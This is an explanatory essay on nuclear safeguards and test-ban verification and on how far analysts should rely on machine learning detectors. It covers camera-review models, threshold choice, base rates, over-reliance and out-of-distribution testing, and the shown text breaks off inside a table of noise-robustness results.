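# How far verification analysts should rely on machine learning outputs

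## What verification analysts do and where machine learning enters

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* defines it more generally as a process for confirming whether actors comply with agreed rules or obligations. In the nuclear field, inspectors visit facilities, and instruments keep recording between visits. Analysts at a headquarters or in a national capital examine the material they receive, which may include photographs, radiation measurements, seismic traces, satellite images, trade data or a state's own declarations.

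Some of this material now passes first through a machine learning model, a program that has learned patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The model gives the analyst an output, such as a flag on an image, a label, a measurement, a score, a ranking or a paragraph of text. The analyst must then accept the output, check it or set it aside, often with little idea why the model produced it.

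### What each kind of verification tries to establish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, through measures called safeguards. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material. Many have added an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency wants to know whether the declared material is where the state says it is and whether the state has left anything out. The second question is much harder to answer, as the agency's annual conclusions show. For 2025 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 63 states with additional protocols, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed.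 The Egyptian news report *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (elbalad.news) gives these figures from the agency's annual statement.

Inspectors count and measure items, take samples, and compare a plant with the design information that the state supplied. They also install the cameras and seals that cover the time between visits, as the tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or a piece of equipment. Laboratories analyse the samples, while analysts at headquarters study satellite images, trade information and open sources. A "State evaluation group", a team responsible for one country, then weighs all the evidence together, and committees review its reports. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out this chain. A model's output usually enters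 near the start. People later in the chain may catch an error, or they may never learn that a model contributed to what they are reading.

Nuclear-test monitoring has the narrower aim of detecting and locating nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, also in Vienna, collects data from a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactivity. Software assembles the signals into a list of possible events. Analysts correct the list, remove events that did not happen and add some that the software missed. Nearly all the events on the list are earthquakes or mining blasts. The organisation passes data and event lists to governments and leaves their experts to judge whether a test has taken place.

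When an arms control treaty limits the weapons themselves, analysts check their number, type and location. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, capped deployed strategic warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. The parties exchanged declarations, inspected each other's bases and watched each other by satellite. Analysts who verify such treaties work for one of the parties, and much of their evidence stays secret.

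No single stream of data is conclusive in any of these fields. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that in safeguards, confidence comes from surveillance, sampling and accounting together, and that losing even one weakens the system over time. North Korea is the extreme case. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009, so outsiders depend on satellite images, seismic data and traces of radioactive xenon in the air. An analyst can rely more on a machine learning model when a separate source of evidence would expose its mistakes.

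### The workload and the tools

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the IAEA's workload figures for 2025, from a video shown at the opening of the agency's November 2026 safeguards symposium. These can be compared with the IAEA's summary for 2023.

| Activity | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Field verifications | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
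| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |

The number of satellite images rose by more than half in two years, while the other figures hardly changed or fell. Even the figures that stayed flat represent a lot of material to review. A camera that took one picture every ten minutes would produce about 52,000 a year, and 1,400 such cameras would produce more than 70 million. Around 2021, the IAEA had about 870 safeguards staff, of whom about 275 were inspectors who regularly went into the field. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, Massimo Aparo, who heads the Department of Safeguards, described the operating environment as more financially strained than ever before. The volume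 of material and the limits on staff and money help explain why the agency wants a machine to do the first pass.

By the middle of 2025 it had put several tools to work, which the IAEA lists in its report for that year:

- A deep-learning model (one built from many layers of simple computing units) reviews surveillance images, with authorization at seven facilities in Canada and validation for one in Japan.
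- Machine learning helps to collect and process open-source information, and a safeguards analyst validates the items.
- A document-processing system helps to turn paper declarations into data that staff once typed in by hand.
- A chatbot, running on a language model without an outside connection, gives staff administrative support.

*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, says that machine learning already helps the agency with satellite imagery.

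The agency says the camera model has substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on review. That is a real gain, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is, because an inspector who looks only at the flagged pictures finishes early whether or not the model has missed something.

Other uses are still in development or have only been proposed. Engineers are writing computer-vision software to help a robot check spent fuel under water more autonomously. The agency's experts have suggested using models that handle images and text together to detect unexpected movements in surveillance footage, and models that predict when a camera will fail. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026), a strategy document, seeks outside support for better detection of changes in large volumes of data and for processing many languages on a network not connected to the internet.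 Researchers elsewhere have tried models that read seals from photographs and models that scan seismic records for events that routine processing missed.

### Where the IAEA draws the line

In January 2025 the IAEA's Department of Safeguards brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for a three-day workshop on AI. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, is favourable to the technology on the whole. It recommends starting with simple models for well-defined tasks and building internal benchmarks so that staff can test satellite-image models under safeguards conditions. It also includes specific cautions about language models. It states that AI outputs "still need human validation" and that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

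It is unclear how binding this is, because the document's disclaimer says its views are those of the participants, and its foreword promises only that the workshop's insights will inform internal policies and guidelines. The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the models of early 2025 were not good enough, in which case the limit should loosen as models improve, and they have improved a great deal since. Or it might mean that people must draw safeguards conclusions however good the model is, because an institution answers to its member states for those conclusions. The workshop's insistence on human control of "findings and conclusions" fits the second reading better, and on that reading progress in AI does not loosen the limit.

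Human validation is the weaker of the two safeguards in practice, because the term can mean anything from opening every image to glancing at a screen of flags before pressing a button.

The sentence from 2025 is still the nearest thing to a public rule, and later documents have mostly added intentions. The January 2026 strategy announced "SGAi", an initiative to identify uses for AI and deploy it while ensuring responsible use through "policies, procedures and governance". The strategy also listed staff literacy in AI among the 17 capabilities for which the department most needs outside support. The symposium of 9 to 12 November 2026 brought around 1,000 participants to Vienna. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) lists the deployment of AI among the topics and, under a separate theme, "operational oversight and lifecycle management of AI tools".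 The second topic shifts the concern from whether to adopt a tool to how to monitor it afterwards. The advances that Aparo highlighted at the opening, as reported by Xinhua, did not include a new rule on reliance.

### The vocabulary of reliance

Suppose a model checks pictures from a camera above a spent-fuel pond for transport casks, the heavy containers that carry fuel away. It gives each picture a score, and the software flags every picture that scores above a set threshold and shows it to the inspector. A hit is a flagged picture that contains a cask, a false alarm is a flagged picture that doesn't, and a miss is a picture that contains a cask but isn't flagged. The base rate is the share of all pictures that contain a cask.

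*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of accuracy when the data differ from those on which developers trained or tested the model. For example, a model that found every cask in testing might begin to miss them after the operator of the pond replaces yellow lamps with white ones. *Drift* is a change over time in the data, or in what they mean, that makes old test results no longer a reliable guide.

*Transparency* is how well a user can understand and predict how the model reaches its outputs. An inspector who knows that the model responds to a cask's outline can expect errors when a crane hides half the cask, but one who sees only a red box on the screen has no such warning.

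*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while *reliance* is what a person does with the output. The two can differ. An inspector with 40,000 pictures to review before a flight home may rate the model poorly on a questionnaire and still look only at the pictures it flagged. A survey of attitudes would record the inspector's low trust but not the heavy reliance, which is the danger.

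*Over-reliance* means relying on an output more than its known accuracy in that kind of case warrants. For example, the inspector clears a month of pictures because the model flagged none, although tests had shown that it does badly when steam rises from the pond. *Under-reliance* means relying on an output less than its known accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst retypes every paper declaration by hand after tests have shown that the software makes fewer mistakes than typists do, and so has less time for other checks. The outcome of a case does not by itself show either fault. Someone who accepts a wrong output has been unlucky rather than over-reliant if outputs of that kind are right 999 times in 1,000.

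The word "calibration" causes confusion because people use it both of analysts and of models. *Calibrated reliance* belongs to the person, who leans on an output as far as its known accuracy in that kind of case warrants and no further. A *calibrated score* belongs to the model, and has a mathematical definition. If s is the stated probability that an output is correct, the scores are calibrated when

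P(output correct | score = s) = s

for every value of s. Of the pictures that the model labels "cask" with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should really show a cask.

Improving a model's scores does not guarantee better decisions, which also depend on how the inspector uses the scores. An inspector may treat 0.6 and 0.95 alike even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Conversely, a model may be overconfident, right only 70 per cent of the time when its score is 0.9, but an inspector who has learned this from its record can discount the score and rely on it sensibly.

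### Why verification is a hard setting

Because violations are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model detects 99 per cent of undeclared movements of material and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless pictures. If one picture in 100,000 shows an undeclared movement, a million pictures contain ten. The model will flag about ten real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so an inspector who checks a flagged picture has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding an undeclared movement. Rarity also makes the model hard to test, because ten real examples are too few to distinguish a model that misses one case in a hundred from one that misses one in ten.

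In practice, the camera model detects objects, and the inspector compares what moved with what the operator declared. The inspector can therefore reach a wrong finding even when the model's label is correct, for instance when a cask is present but the operator's declared explanation for it is false.

The inspected party may also be hiding something. A state that wants to conceal an activity has a reason to seek out the conditions under which a model fails, and it knows where the cameras are. In most software, such failures come from accidents of weather or equipment. Concealment is a practical concern. In a comprehensive assessment that its Board requested in November 2024, the IAEA described the sanitisation of sites in Iran and the lack of credible explanations for undeclared nuclear material at three locations. The Oak Ridge work warns of a newer method, AI-generated false information,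 which could extend to manipulated satellite imagery.

Analysts also seldom learn the true answer, whereas a radiologist can check a reading against a biopsy. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level for a bomb. A year later its fate was still uncertain, according to an AFP dispatch in Space War, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, so a model's estimate of where the material had gone could not have been checked. Sometimes the inspected state does provide confirmation, but it chooses what to reveal. Tiền Phong's *Ảnh vệ tinh hé lộ Triều Tiên xây dựng cơ sở* reported that the IAEA identified a new building at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, as an enrichment plant by comparing satellite images from its construction with photographs that state media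 released after Kim Jong Un visited in June 2026. Cases that a state chooses to reveal are a poor sample of those it would prefer to hide, so a model that does well on revealed cases may do badly on hidden ones.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Nuclear Peace* says that the IAEA's conclusions send signals to neighbours, adversaries and world leaders. A false accusation can damage an innocent state and the agency's standing with every other state it inspects. If the agency wrongly clears a state, it can give a weapons programme the time it needs.

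## Deciding what the model may do and which errors matter most

An inspectorate has to decide what a model may do before anyone can say how accurate it must be. A detector that misses one cask in twenty is useful if the inspector looks at every picture anyway, but a liability if nobody looks at the pictures it doesn't flag. The possible roles range from those in which a person still sees everything to those in which the model's output becomes part of the case for or against a state.

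### The ladder of roles

The least demanding role is *ordering*. The model puts the pictures most likely to show a cask at the front of the queue, and the inspector still looks at all of them. A miss puts an important picture late in the queue, when the inspector is tired, and a false alarm puts a harmless one early. The inspector can catch both. Ordering is less safe when time is short, because an inspector who stops three-quarters of the way through the queue has in effect let the model discard the rest. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* proposes a similarly cautious arrangement, in which the model works in parallel with the expert and supplies a second assessment. The expert still sees all the data, although a wrong second opinion can sway an expert who was right.

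In *flagging*, the inspector examines every flagged picture and only a sample of the others. A false alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss, but a miss will probably stay hidden, because an inspector who samples 2 per cent of the unflagged pictures has a one in fifty chance of drawing any particular one. The sample is more useful for estimating how often the model misses things than for finding what it missed.

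*Discarding* removes the sample, so the inspector sees only what the model keeps. Wrongly keeping a harmless picture still only adds review time, but reviewers can no longer catch a relevant picture the model wrongly discards. That error is found only if a broken seal, a radiation monitor or a fuel count contradicts the cameras and sends someone back to the archive. A facility where those other measures are weak is therefore a poor place to let a model discard anything.

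When a model gives a *measurement*, such as the number of casks in a hall or the state of a seal, its output enters the record as evidence. A miss is a reading that conceals a discrepancy, such as "intact" for a seal that someone has opened. A false alarm indicates a discrepancy where none exists, and it can send inspectors back to a plant or start a dispute with its operator. Inspectors can easily see when a model has drawn a box around a crane instead of a cask, but they can't recognize a wrong number by looking at it and usually need a second measurement by other means to find the error.

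At the top of the ladder, the output *supports a finding* that a state has or has not kept its agreement. A miss can help clear a state that is cheating, and a false alarm can help accuse one that isn't. The State evaluation group and the reviewing committees can catch the error if they know that a model contributed. After their review, only the accused state is likely to object, since a wrongly cleared state will not. The IAEA's 2025 workshop set its limit here, ruling out AI that recommends safeguards conclusions. NEI Magazine's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports similar remarks by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, who listed the analysis of surveillance footage among AI's uses and said that AI still needs a human to make sure it is right.

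This limit is hard to keep. Suppose a model discards 98 per cent of the camera pictures, and a report then says that the cameras recorded no undeclared movement. That finding depends on the model having correctly discarded pictures that no person saw, even though the model recommended nothing. Safeguards findings are usually negative, so this indirect reliance matters more than the possibility of a model's output being used to accuse a government.

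### How a model reviews camera footage

Safeguards cameras run around the clock so that inspectors can later verify that nobody had undeclared access to nuclear material or misused the plant. The IAEA usually has several camera systems at an installation. At some facilities, inspectors spend several person-days reviewing a single month of video, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. Inspectors usually get help from motion detection, which compares successive pictures and marks those that differ. It responds to any change in the scene, so a worker with a ladder can trigger it as easily as a cask can.

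A deep-learning detector responds to what an object looks like. People draw boxes around the casks in a set of pictures, and during training the program adjusts its internal numbers until its boxes roughly match theirs. The usual design is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the picture. Early layers pick up edges and patches of light, and later layers combine them into shapes. For a new picture, the network returns boxes, each with a label and a score.

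Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, tested deep learning on surveillance images of spent-fuel casks. The team, from the IAEA and two American laboratories, chose CANDU reactors (a Canadian heavy-water design) and light-water reactors, along with their dry storage areas, because so many of these plants are under safeguards that reviewing their footage is a particularly heavy burden. The network reached a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent on 475 surveillance images. The team also had some early success using a recurrent network, which processes images in sequence, to indicate when a cask entered or left a pool.

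It is tempting to read 92.9 per cent as "finds 93 casks in 100", but mean average precision is a different quantity. Testers first count a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than a set amount. They then lower the threshold step by step, and at each step they record the precision (the share of the model's boxes that are correct) and the recall (the share of real casks it has found). Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

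AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The mean is taken over the types of object. The figure summarises all thresholds at once, whereas an inspector works at one threshold and needs to know the miss rate there. Precision also depends on how common casks are in the test pictures, so a good score on a set full of casks says little about months of footage in which hardly anything happens.

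By 2024 the experiment had become a working system. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow casks at CANDU plants from the fuel ponds to dry storage. Servers process the camera images automatically, and the results appear in the Next Generation Surveillance Review software, which inspectors use to review footage. This addresses a complaint from the 2021 project that inspectors might wait a long time for an algorithm to run after opening a review. In tests, the networks detected relevant activities far more accurately than motion detection did.

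The system is designed to flag events for inspectors to interpret. It can also fill in a report template with a list of safeguards-relevant activities. This is convenient, but an inspector who approves an entry without opening the pictures gives the model a larger role than flagging, without anyone having decided that it should have one.

A cask detector trained at one plant may be little use at another, where the objects and activities of interest differ. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues) explains that labelling large new sets of pictures takes too much effort, and that the footage is too sensitive to give to outside contractors. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the European Commission's Joint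 Research Centre built to work within these limits, the Next Generation Model Trainer. It trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A large vision network, already trained on other pictures, turns each image into numerical features, and a small classifier learns from the inspector's labels to sort those features into "relevant" and "not relevant". To reduce labelling, the tool uses active learning to pick the images whose labels would improve the model most, and label propagation to extend an inspector's label to similar images, which also copies any mistake in that label.

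With this approach, an inspectorate learns rather little from a test on one camera about how the tool will perform on the next. Based on Xinhua's count of the IAEA's cameras, using the tool everywhere would require more than a thousand small models, each with its own miss rate.

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's own nuclear inspectorate, are now rolling the tool out across the EU. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that it can cut the events for focused manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, while still spotting everything that matters. The cut is impressive, but the centre gives no miss rate with it, and a high enough threshold will shorten any list. Eleven events are also too few to establish the miss rate. Even if all 11 were genuine and a full human review found no others, a detector that finds only 76 per cent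 of such events would still find all 11 about one time in twenty. The tool's role also depends on what "focused" means. Inspectors may still skim the other 689 events, in which case the tool is prioritising their work, or they may skip them, in which case it is deciding which events no one reviews.

The IAEA is at an earlier stage. In mid-2025, when it had authorized its own model at only seven facilities, it planned to add the European trainer to its review software as a second detection method. Its inspectors can save time only by spending less of it on unflagged pictures, so in practice the model's role is probably somewhere between flagging pictures and discarding them.

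Research has moved to general models that handle pictures and text together, which may not need training for each camera. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, brought a toolkit of this kind to a training exercise, processed the pictures overnight and showed participants the results on the last day. The participants liked being able to search by typing a description, which is evidence that the toolkit is convenient but does not show how much it misses.

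### One detector at two thresholds

An invented example shows how the choice of threshold affects an analyst's workload. In a set of 100,000 images, 20 show an undeclared movement. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning it flags 95 per cent of the images that show such a movement, and a specificity of 98 per cent, meaning it leaves 98 per cent of the harmless images unflagged.

The model flags 0.95 × 20 = 19 of the real cases and misses one. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,980 harmless images, or about 2,000 false alarms. The analyst therefore receives about 2,019 flags, of which only 19, or about one in 106, are real.

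Now someone lowers the threshold, so that sensitivity rises to 99 per cent and specificity falls to 90 per cent.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Hits, out of 20 | 19 | 19.8 |
| Misses | 1 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | about 2,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.94% | 0.20% |
| Review time at 10 seconds a flag | 5.6 hours | 27.8 hours |

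At the lower threshold, the detector misses on average one image in every five batches of this size, compared with one in every batch at the higher threshold. But the analyst has to examine five times as many flags, and only about one in 500 is real.

Bayes' rule explains why such an accurate detector gives such poor odds. With base rate b,

P(real | flag) = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)].

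Here b is 0.0002, so before the detector runs, the odds against any given image being real are about 5,000 to 1. A flag at the higher threshold multiplies the odds that the image is real by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. A flag at the lower threshold multiplies them by 0.99/0.10, or about 10. Both increases are far too small to make a flagged image likely to be real, so an analyst at either setting should expect each flag to be false but examine it anyway, which may be hard to keep doing for 28 hours.

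The example ignores the fact that a real detector would also flag casks moving exactly as the operator declared. It also counts images, although inspectors care about events. If the 20 images show 20 separate movements and the detector's errors are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one movement at the higher threshold and an 18 per cent chance at the lower. If they all show one slow movement, the detector needs to flag only one image, and it will almost certainly do so at either threshold unless the same problem, such as steam or a bad angle, hid the cask in all of them. An inspectorate therefore cannot work out how likely it is to miss a cask transfer from the sensitivity per image alone.

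### Whether to prefer false alarms

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States favour the lower threshold. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, they advise developers of safeguards tools to tolerate false alarms more readily than misses. A person can judge a boxed object by looking inside the box, but has to search the whole picture to find an object the model left unmarked. In the group's experiments, people overlooked misses more often than false alarms, increasingly so as the model improved, as Matzen (2022) also reports in *When Does Seeing Become Believing?*. The group adds that a missed target matters more in safeguards than an unnecessary check, and expects working procedures to handle the extra alarms because an analyst with a doubtful positive can ask a colleague or pass it to someone more senior. Analysts have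 no reason to do this with a picture the model didn't flag.

The advice holds up well on review time. In the example, the lower threshold takes about 22 extra hours and finds 0.8 more movements, or about 28 hours of review for each additional movement. An inspectorate should be willing to spend 28 hours to find an undeclared movement of nuclear material, since that is what its cameras are for. The case is weaker if such movements are much rarer than 20 in 100,000, as they surely are at most plants. At one in 100,000, each additional movement takes over 550 hours to find, and the inspectorate might do better to spend the time on another visit.

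A bigger problem is that analysts may stop heeding the alarms. Gastelum and colleagues say they do not want so many false alarms that users begin to ignore the model. The model flags 19 real movements at the higher threshold and 19.8 at the lower one. If the extra 8,000 false alarms make the analyst just over 4 per cent less likely to recognise a real movement, they cancel the gain from the lower threshold, and any further loss of attention leaves the inspectorate worse off than it was at the higher one.

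The Sandia experiments can't show whether attention would fall that far, because their participants were not looking for anything rare. Without a model's help, participants were right on 79 per cent of images overall, 90 per cent of those without a target and 72 per cent of those with one. If those figures describe the same trials, about six images in ten contained a target, compared with two in ten thousand in the camera example. Dismissing a false alarm is easy when the next flag may well be real, but the same person probably would not look as carefully after 400 false ones in a row. The inspectorates' history supports this, since motion detection already errs heavily towards false alarms and the new detectors are largely an attempt to get away from it. An operator with something to hide might even welcome a sensitive camera, because harmless activity in front of it would wear the inspector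 down.

The software can reduce this difficulty by sorting the flags by score. Lowering the threshold adds flags without removing any, so the 2,019 flags from the higher setting still come first, and the 8,000 new ones follow. The analyst can review the first group with full attention, take a break, and then treat the rest as a separate, duller job in which about one picture in 10,000 is real. Grouping consecutive pictures of the same event into one flag shortens both lists. Neither measure reduces sensitivity, so an inspectorate should try both before it gives up the lower threshold.

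A false alarm in camera review is several steps away from a wrong accusation, so the political harm of such an accusation is a weaker objection to false alarms than it first appears. Before a flag could harm a state, the inspector would have to uphold it, the operator's explanation would have to fail, and the State evaluation group would have to believe the result despite what the seals and measurements showed. Still, more flags lead to more mistakes later. If inspectors wrongly uphold one false alarm in 1,000, the higher threshold leads to two unfounded queries to the operator and the lower one to ten. Inspectors looking at unfamiliar equipment may uphold more than that, since the novices in the Sandia work tended to accept the model's false alarms.

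The mere suspicion that the agency blindly follows AI can also do damage. According to the website Citizen Portal, Grossi has had to deny publicly that it blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform", and he insisted that men and women inspect and draw the conclusions. A government under investigation could more easily attack that denial if it could show that 499 of every 500 flags were false, even if the flags had contributed little to the case.

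The Sandia advice is therefore sound when the model discards material, because nobody in the review room can recover a miss and a false alarm takes only ten seconds to deal with, provided that the software sorts the flags and someone measures whether analysts still recognise the real ones. It matters little when the model only orders material, because the inspector sees everything at any threshold. It is bad advice when the output is a measurement that goes on record or supports a finding against a state, because fewer people then check a false alarm before it leads to an accusation. A single detector can serve more than one of these roles if it has more than one threshold, such as a low one for showing a picture to the inspector and a much higher one for writing an event into a draft report.

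## Testing whether the model holds up in the conditions of use

The miss rates in the worked example, 5 per cent at one threshold and 1 per cent at the other, were assumptions. A real detector's miss rates have to be measured, and the measurement is of little use unless the test conditions resemble those in which inspectors will use the model. Engineers can partly make up for limited testing of an ordinary instrument by reasoning from its design, but they can rarely do that with a deep network. The experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop accepted that some models would remain black boxes, but still wanted the outputs rigorously validated.

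### Why a random share of the data misleads

Developers usually pool all the data they can get, set aside a random share, train the model on the rest and report its accuracy on that share. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (2023), by Anderson, Stewart and colleagues at four American national laboratories, argues that this method often fails in verification, where data are sparse, the events that matter are rare and errors are seldom random.

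Suppose the camera above the fuel pond takes a picture every ten minutes and a cask stands in view for six hours, so that it appears in 36 pictures. A random fifth of them, about seven, go into the test set and the other 29 into the training set. The model is then tested on a cask that also appears in its training pictures, taken from the same angle and under the same lamps, ten minutes earlier or later. A high score shows that the model can recognise a cask it was trained on, but the inspector needs to know whether it will recognise one next year or at another plant.

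*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025), a review of nuclear engineering models, helps to explain the difference. A model makes errors even within the range of its training data if the data are noisy or have gaps. Outside that range, the error tends to grow quickly. A random share of the data lies almost entirely inside the range, so testing on it measures the smaller kind of error.

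Testing is even harder when the event that matters is rare. If an archive holds ten examples, a random fifth held back for testing will contain two on average, and about one time in ten it will contain none. Cross-validation, in which developers rotate the held-back share until every example has been used for testing, uses all ten examples but adds no new ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model can detect rare events. In the earlier example, with 20 undeclared movements in 100,000 images, a model that never flagged anything would be right about 99.98 per cent of the images.

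Leakage can also occur when developers test a model, change it, test it again on the same held-back data and keep the version that did best. They never train on those data, but their choices come to depend on them. Anderson and colleagues warn that this inflates the expected performance. In an invented example, a team builds 20 versions of a detector, each of which truly misses 10 per cent of casks, and tests them all on the same 60 casks. A typical version misses six. If the versions err independently, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one misses two or fewer, and the team will report that version's miss rate as 3 per cent or lower. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still makes the model look better than it is.

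The remedy is to give the final test data to someone outside the development team, who uses them only once. This is difficult when examples are scarce, because a test set becomes less useful each time the developers see its results. An inspectorate with ten real examples may have to choose between using them to improve the model and keeping them back to test it.

### What a small test can prove

Suppose the final test goes perfectly. How much that proves depends on the number of cases. Let p be the model's true miss rate and n the number of independent test cases that contain the thing sought. The chance of getting through all of them without a miss is

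(1 − p)^n.

A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence can rule out any miss rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no misses in 60 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. With no misses in 300, it could be as high as about 1 per cent. A model that finds all 60 casks may be excellent, but 60 trials are too few to distinguish it from one that misses one cask in 20.

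The rule applies to independent cases, and 300 pictures of one cask count as little more than one case. Real examples are also rare. At the base rate in the worked example, testers would have to collect 1.5 million images to get 300 undeclared movements, so they use declared cask movements as stand-ins. This is reasonable if the detector responds to the cask and has no information about the declaration, and if an undeclared cask would look the same. Harmless pictures are plentiful, so testers can measure false alarms very precisely. A specification sheet may give the false alarm rate to a tenth of a per cent next to a miss rate based on a few dozen casks, and the two figures will look equally reliable.

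### Splitting by site, sensor, region and date

A better test keeps whole groups of data out of training. To estimate how well a cask detector will work at a new plant, developers train it on every plant but one, test it on the plant they left out, and repeat this for each plant. They can do the same with sensors or regions. To test performance over time, they train on earlier data and test on later data, which also gives some early warning of drift.

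Fjeldsted, Morrow and colleagues (2024), in *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Isotope Identification*, used this kind of design for gamma spectra. These spectra record how many gamma rays a detector counts at each energy, which reveals the radioactive isotopes present. They trained four classifiers on one dataset and tested them on twelve others that varied in distance to the source, shielding and background radiation. They also measured how similar each test set was to the training set and related that similarity to the classifiers' performance. Before relying on a model somewhere new, an inspector could use such a measure to check whether the readings there resemble any the model has handled well. One classifier, which combines many small decision trees, did significantly better than the rest on barium-133, cobalt-60, caesium-137 and europium-152. None of these is a nuclear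 material, so the ranking may not hold for uranium or plutonium.

Sensors of the same make can differ too. The IAEA is adopting a portable gamma spectrometer, the H3D M400, as its main field instrument for measuring uranium enrichment. It contains four crystals of cadmium zinc telluride, each divided into an 11-by-11 grid, and performance varies within the crystals. *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025) reports tests on six units. A model trained on spectra from only one unit may have learned that unit's quirks along with the physics.

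Splitting by site leaves few trials for the 3/n rule, because each plant counts as only one when predicting whether the model will work at the next plant. Even if the IAEA's camera model worked well at all seven of its Canadian facilities, and those were a random sample of similar plants, the exact form of the rule would not rule out failure at about a third of the others. More footage from the same seven would not change this. The agency authorizes the model one facility at a time, which is slow but avoids having to guess about the next plant.

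Satellite images raise the same problem on the scale of countries. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Learning Models*, Skurikhin, Gopalan and Klein (2023) compared ten image models at Los Alamos National Laboratory, using a public collection of 31,500 overhead pictures from many locations, sorted into 45 categories such as thermal power stations, storage tanks and harbours. They tested each model on 6,300 of the pictures and then on ten altered copies of that test set. They rotated pictures by up to 90 degrees, changed the contrast slightly, and deliberately changed the brightness by more than it varied in the originals, to imitate different sunlight and viewing angles.

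Models first trained on a large general set of photographs were more accurate than models trained only on the overhead pictures, and their results varied much less from one altered copy to another. Among these pre-trained models, two transformers (networks that relate every patch of a picture to every other patch) were the most robust to the changes. An older convolutional network, ResNet50, was nearly as accurate on the unaltered pictures but less robust on the altered ones, so a buyer who had seen only the ordinary test would have had little reason to prefer the transformers.

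These results are better evidence of how the model handles changes in light and angle than of how it handles new regions. The test pictures came from the same mixed collection as the training pictures, so a model tested on a harbour had probably trained on harbours in similar places. A regional test would keep a whole region, such as Central Asia, out of training. *Building Performance Evaluation Framework of Foundation Models for Nonproliferation Applications*, a companion paper by Skurikhin, Flynn and colleagues (2023), supports the need for such a test. It warns that large general models may be limited in nuclear work by too little variety in the available data and by bias in the data they were first trained on. These models also learn from vast public collections that may already include the best-known nuclear sites, so a site such as Yongbyon may not be new to a model even if it is left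 out of the final stage of training.

### How quickly accuracy falls under noise

When no data from the new conditions exist, testers can degrade the data they have and measure how the model performs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory did this with spectrograms, pictures that show how a signal's strength at each frequency changes over time. Anderson and colleagues report the accuracy of two networks as the noise rises. One is a standard image network, ConvNeXt-Base, and the other is a "neural stochastic differential equation", which adds random noise to the network's own calculations so that its answers depend less on fine detail.

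| Noise level | Standard network | Alternative | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.4% | 87.5% | +3.1 |
| 0.10 (printed as 0.01, probably in error) | 71.9% | 75.0% | +3.1 |
| 0.15 | 56.3% | 62.5% | +6.3 |
| 0.20 | 56.3% | 53.1% | −3.1 |
| 0.25 | 25.0% | 40.6% | +15.6 |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 21.9% | +9.4 |
| 0.75 | 3.1% | 9.4% | +6.3 |
| 1.00 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0 |

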